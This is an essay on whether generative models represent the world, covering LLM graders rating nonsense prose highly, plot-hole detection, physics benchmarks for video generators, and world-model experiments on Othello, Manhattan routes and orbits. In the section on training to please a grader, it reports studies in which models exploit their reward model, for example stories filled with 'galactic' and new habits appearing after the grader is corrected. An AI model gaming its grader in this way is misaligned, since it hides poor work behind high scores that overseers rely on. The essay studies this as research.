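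The most extreme versions no longer mentioned the man, the street or the camera. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and GPT rated it highly. The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even when they reasoned before answering, so a hasty first impression does not explain this well. The AFP report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

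A model could detect that a passage describes nothing and still score it highly for literary quality, just as critics have praised modernist poems that are equally hard to follow. A high score therefore does not show that the model failed to detect the incoherence. Asking the model what happens in the passage, or having it score sense and style separately, would help to show whether it did. Shuffling the words would also help, because if the shuffled version scored just as well, the vocabulary alone would account for the rating.

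Another of Heilig's results is harder to explain as a matter of taste. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument, the nonsense could make GPT's evaluation more or less favorable, although it contributed nothing to the reasoning.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and he later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. His publication may also have put the phrases into the training data. In either case, later tests need new phrases, because a model could handle the old ones correctly without any change in how it responds to similar phrases.

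Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that nonsense could "short circuit" a model's judgment but doubted that people were so different. Lincoln Michel's *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (2026) lends his doubt some support. It discusses a prize-winning story published by Granta, which the judges praised for its "lyrical precision" but Michel found full of nonsensical metaphors. He suspected that an AI had written it, though nobody had established this when he wrote, and added that people write this sort of prose too. If he is right about the metaphors, human judges rewarded a story full of nonsense, whether or not an AI wrote it.

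### Training to please a grader

Heilig's explanation for GPT-5's prose is that OpenAI trained the model to write text that other language models would score highly, and that such text need not make sense to people. In training of this kind, the model writes a group of stories for the same prompt, and a grader gives each story a score. The advantage of story i is its score minus the group's average:

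Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes stories with a positive advantage (a score above the average) more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the average score is 6, a plain, coherent story gets 5.5, and an ornate, incoherent one gets 8. Their advantages are −0.5 and +2, so the model shifts towards the ornate story. The calculation does not depend on whether the model represents the scene correctly.

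Heilig's ratings suggest that machine graders can have the necessary weakness. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and machine judgments of stories without telling either who had written them. People found the human and AI stories similar in quality, with significant differences on only two of 11 dimensions. The machine judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one of them a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and fluency. The study did not test nonsense. In training, uniform perfect scores would make every story's advantage zero, so they would neither reward nonsense over sense nor discourage it.

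The weakness is older than today's models. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes an automatic scorer for creative answers that rewarded length and originality but could not check whether an answer was appropriate. Its makers could get high scores with long strings of random words related to a door. For *Paranoid Transformer* (2020), researchers labelled 1,000 fragments of generated text, marking the more disturbing and aphoristic ones as good, and trained a machine critic on the labels. The system's output included "a sudden feeling of austin lemons". Language models of that period often wrote fluent nonsense anyway, so this example is mainly of historical interest.

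A more recent experiment shows how a grader's quirks can spread through a model's writing. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write short stories. The only reward was the score from a second network that had learned from people's choices between pairs of stories. If this grader gives two stories the scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

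P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The grader's scores kept rising over 200 training steps. On an outside benchmark, also judged by a language model, the stories peaked at 58.9, then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In another run, a language model looked for suspicious habits in the high-scoring stories, and the training penalised those habits. That run's stories finished at 60.5 on the benchmark, although the grader scored them lower.

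Both runs started from the same network. A short period of training on scores probably didn't erase what the network knew about people and objects, so a change in writing habits better explains the decline. But a story with "galactic" in it can be coherent, so the experiment supports the general mechanism without showing that it produces incoherent stories. It also shows that the mechanism doesn't require a machine's own taste, because this grader had learned from human choices.

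Correcting the grader may not be enough. In a parallel experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues retrained the grader with about 15,000 extra pairs of replies chosen to counter the habits it had rewarded. The model in training then exploited the grader through other habits, most of them new. A grader that had learned to recognise Heilig's test phrases could likewise still reward other nonsense.

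Heilig's account of how OpenAI trained GPT-5 is plausible, because developers do use language models to grade open-ended tasks. But he inferred it from the prose and the ratings, which don't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

### Plot holes

Stories can also contradict themselves in plain language. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, studied continuity errors, which are statements that the rest of the story implies are false. To create examples, they had a language model take a fact from the opening of a tale, rewrite the tale with that fact reversed, and join the original opening to the rewritten remainder. After people checked the results, the test set contained 207 tales with an error and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

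The models had to say whether each story contained an error, so guessing would give 50%. Nine English students scored 76% on a sample of 50 stories, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, matched them. GPT-4o scored 64%. Extra reasoning did not help OpenAI's o1, which scored 71% at its lowest setting and 69% at its highest. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, no model exceeded 61%. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

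The team then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for continuity errors in generated text, with a second pass to check its verdicts. It flagged errors in 31% of one set of original fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of any summariser. When models retold tales in a modern setting, the rate rose from 14% for the originals to 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's versions and 53% for GPT-4o-mini's.

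In one story, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. Some modern retellings kept a talking horse but had no character react to it, which is normal in a fairy tale but bizarre in a modern city.

The detector made mistakes, but its results on the test set allow a rough correction for the retellings. It classified 74% of the 414 tales correctly and flagged 14% of the unaltered ones. If those had no errors, it must have caught about 62% of the planted errors. When a share p of the retellings contains an error, the detector should flag a share q:

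q = 0.62p + 0.14(1 − p)

Solving for p gives about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates assume that the detector works equally well on retellings. That is doubtful, because Sclar and colleagues found that models sometimes wrongly flagged fairy-tale conventions as inconsistencies, and a modern setting could make such errors more common. The summaries are even harder to assess because the originals were longer, and the detector did much worse on long tales.

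### Reward or missing representation

If Heilig's explanation is right, an incoherent metaphor is stronger evidence about the reward than about what the model represents, because a model that represents the scene well would still write such metaphors if its grader rewarded them.

Random sampling could have the same effect. A user who posted *GPT-5 has a temperature issue* on OpenAI's developer forum complained of "light nonsense" in the model's fiction. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. At zero, it always picks the most likely word, and the user found that this removed most of the problems. However, the user had also switched to a different version of GPT-5, which may have been what helped. A fair comparison would run one model on the same prompts at zero and at a higher temperature.

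One inexpensive way to test whether incoherence comes from training that rewards literary style or from how the model represents events is to ask it to narrate the same events in literary and in plain prose. If only the literary version is incoherent, the model can keep track of the events, and the style is probably causing the problem. If both versions contain the same contradiction, literary style cannot explain it. Researchers should also ask the model questions about the scene, such as who is in the room and what each person knows. Good answers would suggest that a model whose story is incoherent has knowledge it doesn't use in its writing, and researchers could look for further signs of that knowledge in its activations.

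Developers can run a stronger test because they have copies of a model from before and after training with a grader. If Heilig's explanation is right, incoherence should rise with the grader's score, and a little further training with a grader that penalises incoherence should reduce it, even in kinds of story that this training did not include. If the earlier copy is just as incoherent when it attempts the same style, the grader did not cause the problem, though it may have failed to correct it.

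If the reward is to blame, the grader, which is often a language model itself, may detect the incoherence but give it little weight, or may not detect it at all. The low scores on longer stories suggest that graders from early 2025 would have missed many plot holes. If so, training could have done little to discourage them.

The sleeping dragon probably has a different cause from the coffee that stamps the truth. The summary went wrong without ornate language, and the model was given the full tale, including the brothers who wake the dragon. It may have lost track of the dragon's state, or it may have kept track and left out the waking as too minor. Giving the model only its own summary and asking what is wrong with it would help distinguish these explanations. A model that can keep track of the dragon should point out that nobody has woken it.

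## Tests of physical events in generated video

A generated video shows an event unfolding, so researchers can check it against what would really happen. They give the generator a written prompt, a single image or a few seconds of film, and it produces a clip, usually five to ten seconds long. Some researchers compare the clip with a recording of the real event. Others have people or a vision-language model check it against a rubric, a list of conditions a correct video must meet. Still others track the objects in the clip and test whether their positions and timings obey a physical law.

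### Physics-IQ

The best-known test of the first kind is Physics-IQ, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed 66 small experiments, each twice from three angles, for eight seconds at a time. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 of the experiments involve solid objects, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the chain reaction should stop at the duck.

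The generator receives the first three seconds of film, or only the last frame of those three seconds if it can't take more than one frame. In the domino scene, that frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Most generators also receive a description of the scene that leaves out what happens next. Each generator then has to produce the remaining five seconds.

Because the camera never moves, a program can find motion by marking every pixel whose brightness changes by more than a set amount. It does this for the real and the generated video and measures how far the marked regions M overlap, as their intersection over union (IoU):

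IoU = |M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|

IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Spatial IoU merges all the frames before comparing, so it measures only where things moved. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the videos frame by frame, so it also measures when they moved. A weighted version measures how much motion occurred at each spot, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth measure is the mean squared difference between pixel values, which also penalises an object that changes colour.

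Even two takes of the same real experiment don't match perfectly, with an average spatial IoU of 0.68 and an average spatiotemporal IoU of 0.54. Motamed's team therefore scaled the combined score so that a second real take gets 100.

Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score, 29.5, when it received the film clip. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, and OpenAI's first Sora had the lowest score, 10.0. To measure realism, the team showed pairs of real and generated videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and had it pick out the generated one. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure. Gemini identified them correctly only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, compared with at least 74.8% for every other generator.

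In one of Runway's videos, each frame looks real but the sequence is impossible. A burning match moves down into a glass of water. When the flame touches the water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it. Motamed and colleagues see a hint of partial understanding in the candle, since candles and matches go together. But a generator could learn that association without learning what water does to a flame.

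The paper reports that realism and physical understanding are uncorrelated. The correlation across eight entries was −0.46, which is not statistically significant, and the published scores give about +0.2 when Sora is excluded. Sora lost some points for cutting between shots and moving the camera against instructions, which may come from training on artistic video. In the version that Motamed and colleagues (2026) later published, human viewers found VideoPoet's video more physically plausible than Sora's in 19 of 25 comparisons, so the metrics alone don't explain Sora's low score. The results show that realistic-looking video can get physics wrong, but eight entries are too few to show that realism and physical understanding are unrelated.

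### More recent scores

Those generators are now obsolete. On the same benchmark, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 43.8 when continuing from an image and 59.7 when continuing from a clip. The clip score is twice VideoPoet's, and it rose to 63.4 when a separate physics-scoring method guided the generator and picked the best of several candidates. That method did not use the real recording, so Cosmos 3 can evidently produce better continuations than it usually does.

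Flaws in the benchmark caused part of the earlier shortfall. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 test videos in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They found unclear prompts in 69 and irrelevant motion in the reference film in 59. They corrected both problems, changed the scoring formula and retested six generators. Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, fell from first place to third, and another generator fell from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts, largely because it moved the camera less.

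*Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the latest scores on the corrected benchmark. Of the generators tested without added help, MiniMax H3 scored highest when given an image, with 36.4, and LTX-2.5 scored highest when given a clip, with 44.7. These scores are not comparable with Cosmos 3's because the formula and the reference films have changed.

Liu's team also reviewed 100 videos each from MiniMax H3 and a version of Wan 2.2. In most of the failures, the expected event never happened or a different event replaced it. In one video, a ball that should roll down a glass panel goes back onto the table.

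The team then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plan the next event, a second or so at a time, while the video generator drew it. A program checked each short clip and had the generator try again if the event was missing. MiniMax H3's scores rose to 38.4 when it started from an image and 47.4 when it started from a clip. A good planner should have helped more if the generator's main difficulty was choosing the right event, so the modest gain suggests that drawing the event is also hard, as it was for image generators that had to show a book driving in a nail. The planner may also have made mistakes, and the metrics penalise a correct event if it happens at a different time than in the recorded video.

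### Measuring the physics directly

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight video generators 40 tasks, each with a starting image and a prompt, and collected four videos per task from each generator. Their software tracks the objects and tests whether the measurements fit a physical law, without reference recordings for comparison. The top score was only 57, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in October 2026 (*Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考*).

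They chose relationships that hold whatever the scale of the picture. A ball thrown at 45 degrees, for example, should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels before landing at the same height. The software can measure both lengths in pixels and needs neither the ball's speed nor the strength of gravity. Most measures turn an error e into a score s with the formula

s = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a is the error that halves the score. For the task that compares the periods of a long and a short pendulum, a is 0.20, so a 20% error earns half marks.

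A vision-language model also rates each video from 0 to 100 for consistency, meaning that the right objects stay visible and the required event can be observed. The total score is 0.15C + 0.85P, where C is this rating and P is the physics score. If C is below 80, P counts as zero.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

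| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97 | 98 | 93 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 96 | 50 | 0 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Free fall | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside | 15 | 0 | 0 |

All eight generators did well with connected vessels, where a nearly still picture can be correct. Free fall is a more revealing test, and according to 机器之心, the free-fall videos averaged 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics. The ball stays visible and moves smoothly, but in the examples from Seedance and Wan it falls at a roughly constant speed instead of speeding up. Slow motion can't explain this, because the test is whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, and a real fall would still pass if the whole video were slowed evenly.

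A score of zero is harder to interpret. MiniMax H3 got one for melting ice because its ice didn't melt. The video shows a failure to follow the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the generator would have gotten the water level right.

### Tasks with goals and rules

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether video generators can carry out a task on screen. Its 27 types of task include driving a toy car through a maze, untying a knot and packing a bag. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rates how much of the task the video completes and counts rule violations. The final score is the product of the two ratings, so a video loses marks if the car reaches the exit by driving through walls, or if it breaks no rules but never moves. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 51.0 out of 100. MiniMax H3 scored 44.4, Sora 2 36.7 and Google's Veo 3.1 32.0.

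He and colleagues describe three common types of failure. In a physical collapse, the video shows something physically impossible. In one video, a laptop tilts up while a cup lying on its lid stays where it is instead of rolling down. A rule violation can be physically plausible, as when a car leaves the track it was supposed to stay on. In an object or state inconsistency, later frames contradict earlier ones about what exists or what has already happened, as when a second car appears partway through a maze.

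The cup is a clear mismatch error, with only one necessary consequence missing. The team suggests that generators omit physical causes when a prompt specifies a particular result. If so, the same generator should handle the cup better in a video that shows only a cup on a tilting surface. If it failed there too, that would suggest a more general problem.

The team also decoded unfinished videos from four open generators to find out when the errors arise. They did this at several points between the first and fortieth denoising steps, and checked whether the solution shown had changed. A wrong solution became a right one in fewer than 1% of cases between any two of these points. Between steps 10 and 20, about a quarter of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another. Later steps therefore mostly refined the solution from the early steps, even if it broke the rules.

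### The case for Veo 3

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a more favourable view. It argues that Google's Veo 3 can solve many visual tasks it was not trained for, from finding the edges of objects to completing mazes. Three of the Physics-IQ researchers, including Robert Geirhos, are co-authors. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

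Success within ten attempts is a generous standard. If all the mazes were equally hard, a generator that succeeded on 14% of single attempts would solve about 78% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). The result is therefore compatible with Veo 3.1's low score on VGI-Bench, where most of the tasks are different and every violation lowers the score.

A generator used to plan a robot's movements would have to be right nearly every time. But a success can count for more than a failure when the question is whether an ability exists. If a generated video shows a car staying in the corridors of an unfamiliar maze and reaching the exit, that is good evidence that the generator has some ability to handle layout, even if most attempts fail. It is not evidence that the generator would correctly show a cup rolling off a laptop.

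### Mood and the course of events

Physics benchmarks deliberately leave out mood. Rädsch's revised prompts, for instance, ask every generator for "a realistic scientific demonstration". *EmoWorld*, an August 2026 paper on emotion in generated video, argues that generators entangle atmosphere, emotional cues and the progress of events. If that is right, changing one will often disturb the others. Asking for a sadder birthday party might dim the room, as intended, but also stop anyone from blowing out the candles.

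The generator might still represent the party well but be unable to change the mood separately. Researchers could test this with measurements like Gao's, by having a generator show a vase falling off a table in a cheerful, a neutral and a menacing scene and measuring the fall in each. If the vase accelerates correctly only in the neutral scene, the mood is interfering with an event that the generator can otherwise depict. If it falls at a constant speed in all three, the mood is not causing the error.

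### Unreliable judges

Many benchmarks use a vision-language model as judge, and the choice of model matters a lot. When He and colleagues compared judges with human preferences between pairs of videos, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human preference 73% of the time, GPT-5-mini 64%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 48%, which is about chance.

Judges are especially weak on physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) assesses a video by asking many small questions about it. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics, but judging errors could explain part of the gap between objects and physics. Gao and colleagues report that, in the same study, GPT-5.5 answered 88% of questions about objects correctly and only 65% of those about physics. If a judge with that accuracy erred equally often on correct and incorrect physics, even a flawless video would score only about 0.65 for physics.

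Direct measurement avoids some of these problems. Gao's team tested their software on 480 simple animations that obeyed the relevant physical laws, and the average physics score was 97.5. On real generated videos, which are messier, the software ranked pairs the same way as a human rater 52% of the time. Two human raters agreed only 57% of the time, so people are a poor standard for this task too.

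Some tests also require skills that have little to do with events. *Apple-π* (2026) is a benchmark of mechanics on which the best video generator scored 0.473 out of 1. In one exercise, the generator must choose the correct formula from four options and produce a video that ends with it written on a white background. Wan 2.2 scored 0.009 on this exercise. Guessing would produce the right choice a quarter of the time, so the low score suggests that Wan couldn't write out an answer at all. The score is almost no evidence of whether Wan can show a ball falling.

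### Prompts and multiple futures

A prompt can spoil a test by revealing the outcome. If the prompt says that a paper towel turns blue as it soaks up a liquid, the generator only has to illustrate the sentence. Rädsch and colleagues compare a good prompt to an exam question, which should give a person enough information to predict the result without stating it.

A prompt can also give too little information, so that a physically plausible video scores badly. In one Physics-IQ scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original prompt didn't indicate the ball's speed, and in one generator's video the ball stopped before reaching the duck. A slow ball might well do that, but the video scored badly because the real ball hit the duck. The revised prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity but leaves the generator to predict only the effects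 of the collision.

Giving a video generator the solution to a task may not help it much. For some of their tasks, He and colleagues wrote prompts that spelled out the whole solution. A few generators improved, mostly commercial ones, but the gains were limited. Those generators had trouble both finding solutions and carrying them out, though some movements are also hard to describe precisely.

A single recording is a harsh standard even when the prompt is good. If a generated ball follows the real ball's path but lags behind it by slightly more than its own width, its spatial IoU will be close to 1 and its spatiotemporal IoU close to 0, even though its motion may be physically possible. The second real take doesn't solve this, because it shows only how much the result varies when the experimenters repeat the same set-up, and a still image can be compatible with many set-ups, including different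 speeds. Liu and colleagues found that their event planner raised scores by an average of 5.8 points when generators started from an image and 4.3 when they started from a clip. They attribute the smaller gain to the fact that a clip already shows the motion under way.

A low Physics-IQ score can therefore come from a generator that represents the scene well but produces another possible future. A low score also rarely shows which knowledge is missing, because a single test often involves several physical laws, as *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

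The ball that falls at a constant speed is stronger evidence than most of these scores. Software measured the fall, so the result doesn't depend on how well a judge understands physics. A heavy ball in free fall speeds up no matter when it was released or how fast the video plays, so no correct continuation of the video could show it falling at a constant speed. The generators that produced this motion were not applying the law of free fall, whether or not their activations contain anything like it.

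## Models trained on worlds whose rules are known

When a commercial video generator shows a ball falling at a constant speed, outsiders can't easily tell why, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. The training set may have contained thousands of falling balls, or mostly drifting balloons. A correct fall would also be hard to interpret, since the generator might have copied a similar clip.

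Researchers can program a small simulated world and train a model from scratch on what happens in it. Because they wrote the rules and know every training example, they can test the model on cases that the rules cover but the examples don't. A model that has learned the rules should get these cases right, while one that relies on remembered examples should produce something close to the nearest example.

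### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on videos of a flat world of coloured shapes. In the simplest of three scenarios, a ball moves sideways at a constant speed. In the second, two balls collide without losing energy, and in the third, a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. The world is 10 units wide, and each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. In the training videos, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second.

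The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generates the other 29. A program then finds the centre of each ball from its coloured pixels and calculates its velocity v in every frame. For a video with N balls and T usable frames, the error is the average difference from the simulator's velocity v*:

e = (1/NT) Σ |v − v*|

On new videos within the training range, the models were almost perfect. The error for constant motion fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a large one trained on 3 million. The simulator's videos score 0.010 because the program that measures velocity from pixels is slightly inaccurate.

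On balls whose size or speed was outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as the dataset grew a hundredfold, and a model 50% larger than the large one did no better. Over the 2.9 seconds of generated video, a steady velocity error of 0.427 would put the ball 1.24 units from its correct position, or about 16 pixels if the 128-pixel frame shows the whole world. An error of 0.012 would put it off by less than half a pixel.

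Kang's team also examined what the models do instead of applying the rule. They trained one model on videos of balls moving right at 2.5 to 4 units per second, and another on the same kind of video plus mirror images, in which the balls move left. Then they showed both models slower balls. A ball moving right at 1 unit per second covers 0.2 units in the 0.2 seconds between the first and third frames, and under the rule it should travel 1 more unit in the next second. The slowest ball in the training videos covers 0.5 units in the same 0.2 seconds. A model that copied that ball's speed would move the new ball 2.5 units in the next second, an error of 1.5 units.

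The first model shifted slow balls towards the speeds in its training set. The second sometimes made a slow ball turn round and roll left immediately after the third frame. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour case-based, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example, which was sometimes a mirrored one. A speed of 1 is closer to 2.5 than to −2.5, but after three frames the balls in the two examples are only one unit apart and still overlap, so a network that compares patterns of pixels may confuse them.

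The average errors suggest that the models did more than imitate. In two of the three kinds of test on constant motion, the ball's speed was outside the training range, at either 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6. If the tests covered those ranges evenly, a model that always continued at the nearest training speed would have an average error of about 0.65. The large model's average error was lower, at 0.427, but still far above the roughly 0.01 that following the rule would give.

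The models handled gaps inside the range of training speeds better than speeds outside it. When the training speeds were only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at speeds in between drifted towards the lower or higher speeds, but with a narrower gap most moved correctly. In collisions, the models did well on pairs of speeds that were missing from the training set but surrounded by pairs in it, and badly on pairs beyond its edge.

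### New combinations of familiar objects

Ordinary requests rarely call for a speed that no training video contains, and more often combine familiar things in new ways. Kang's team tested new combinations in a second world, where each video contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as a jar, a standing stick and a movable bar. The movable ones fall and knock into things. Of the 70 possible combinations, the team trained models on up to 60, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept ten for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

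The smallest training set had six combinations, which together covered every pair of objects. When the model was trained on this set, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations abnormal. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, it was still 24%.

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations and not just the amount of video. That is plausible, but this experiment increased both at once, from six combinations and 600,000 videos to 60 combinations and 6 million videos. The last test was also fairly easy. Each test combination differs by a single object from 16 others, and the team held back only nine other combinations, so at least seven of those 16 were in the training set.

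Some of the remaining errors, such as a ball vanishing or a rigid bar breaking and then mending, resemble those in commercial video. In a related test, the training videos showed either a red ball colliding with another ball, or a ball bouncing off a wall with no red ball present. When the model had to combine the two events, the red ball sometimes disappeared after the collision. Kang's team suspects that the model had switched to following the bounce videos.

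### Colour before shape

To find out how a model matches a new scene to old ones, Kang's team trained models on videos in which two features always went together. One training set had only red balls and blue squares. When the team gave the model three frames of a blue ball, the ball became a blue square in the frames the model generated. A red square likewise became a red ball. The shape changed in all 1,400 tests.

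The team compared colour, size, velocity and shape in pairs and found that models prioritise them in that order. When two features conflict, the model tends to keep the one earlier in the list and change the other. Some preferences were slight (models mostly kept both size and velocity, for example), but others were strong. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, a model made slow blue balls much faster but never changed their colour. When the team removed the conflict by using only red balls, the model predicted the speeds accurately.

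The order probably reflects how much of the picture each change affects. Turning a blue ball red alters every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the pixels near its edge. A test with rings checked this explanation, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in the middle. With rings and balls, the model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. It sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring.

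A generator that matched scenes to examples in this way would tend to get the palette right, and therefore much of the mood, but get the events wrong. Mismatch errors have this pattern.

These tests are weaker evidence about what a model could learn. In a world where everything red is round, "red things are round" fits the training videos as well as "things keep their shape" does. People prefer the second rule because they have watched many objects keep their shape, but the model had only the videos, which gave it no reason to choose that rule. A few red squares in the training set would have ruled out the first rule.

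### Taxi routes without a street map

A model can also get nearly all its predictions right without having learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

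Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They turned taxi journeys into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. They trained one model on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random routes.

By the usual measures, all three models had learned the map. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The first model found the shortest route on 97% of trips that weren't in its training set.

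Vafa's team tested two further consequences of having a map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The shortest-route model passed this test for 10% of pairs and the random-wandering model for 50%. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations are possible after only one of them. The shortest-route model identified 20% of these continuations, and the random-wandering model nearly all of them.

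The first test is strict because the team sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as failure. If only 2.3% of continuations produced a disagreement, a model would still fail on half the pairs, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. A score of 50% could therefore come from a model whose map is mostly accurate.

Two other results make that generous reading harder to accept. The team reconstructed the street map implied by the random-wandering model's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate and reconstructed a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional slips don't account for the strange streets in the first.

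The team also tested detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with other legal turns, as if a road were closed. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds, and with 10% replaced it fell below a tenth. The random-wandering model still produced valid routes at least 93% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. Its training data covered many places reached by many paths, while the shortest-route model's data rarely included places off a sensible route.

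### Orbits without a law of force

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits also predicted accurately without learning the rules. Its predicted positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems, but in one of the laws of gravity implied by its answers, force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from every sample of solar systems, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

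*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on the learned codes explained only 86% of the variation in position, which is too crude for the reliable distances that Newton's law requires.

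Liu's team supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned then depended on how far back it could look. By Newton's law, a planet's next position r depends on its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here Δt is a short interval, and GM is the strength of the sun's pull. A network given only the immediate past developed representations of the gravitational force, while one given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued along the curve.

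So this type of network can represent Newton's force, at least in a simplified world with one planet and a fixed sun. The researchers helped it, because they knew which law they were looking for and chose a memory length to suit it. The ellipse-fitting network used a general rule, since every planet in that world moves in an ellipse, rather than copying a remembered orbit. But that rule describes paths rather than forces, so a test of forces alone would underestimate what the network had learned.

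### A board that researchers can edit

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves. It learned to continue a game with legal moves without being shown the board or given the rules. To track whose disc is on each square, it would have to work out every flip from the moves.

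The team could use probes to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board, which showed that the model was using the representation to make its predictions.

In that first study, simple linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. With the discs relabelled this way, a linear probe could read the board, and adding or subtracting a direction in the activations was enough to change how the model represented a square. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models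 in Simple Transformers*, found that such a probe worked even on a model with a single layer. A probe can thus fail because the researcher's labels don't match the categories the model uses.

How coherent the model's board is depends on its training games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained one model on synthetic games and another on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues applied their taxi tests to both, the synthetic-game model treated two openings that led to the same board as equivalent 98% of the time, and the championship model almost never did. When one move in ten was replaced by another legal move, the synthetic-game model still completed at least 97% of its games legally, compared with at most 5% for the championship model. As in Manhattan, experts' choices made worse training data than more varied ones, because experts visit few of the possible positions.

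In their later study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello models use the board for new tasks. They gave every board a random label, trained a model on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different move orders that led to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.71. Othello training improved this score for some other types of network, but it made all of them worse at giving different labels to different boards. They tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. In a related experiment, models trained to output the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right set of legal moves.

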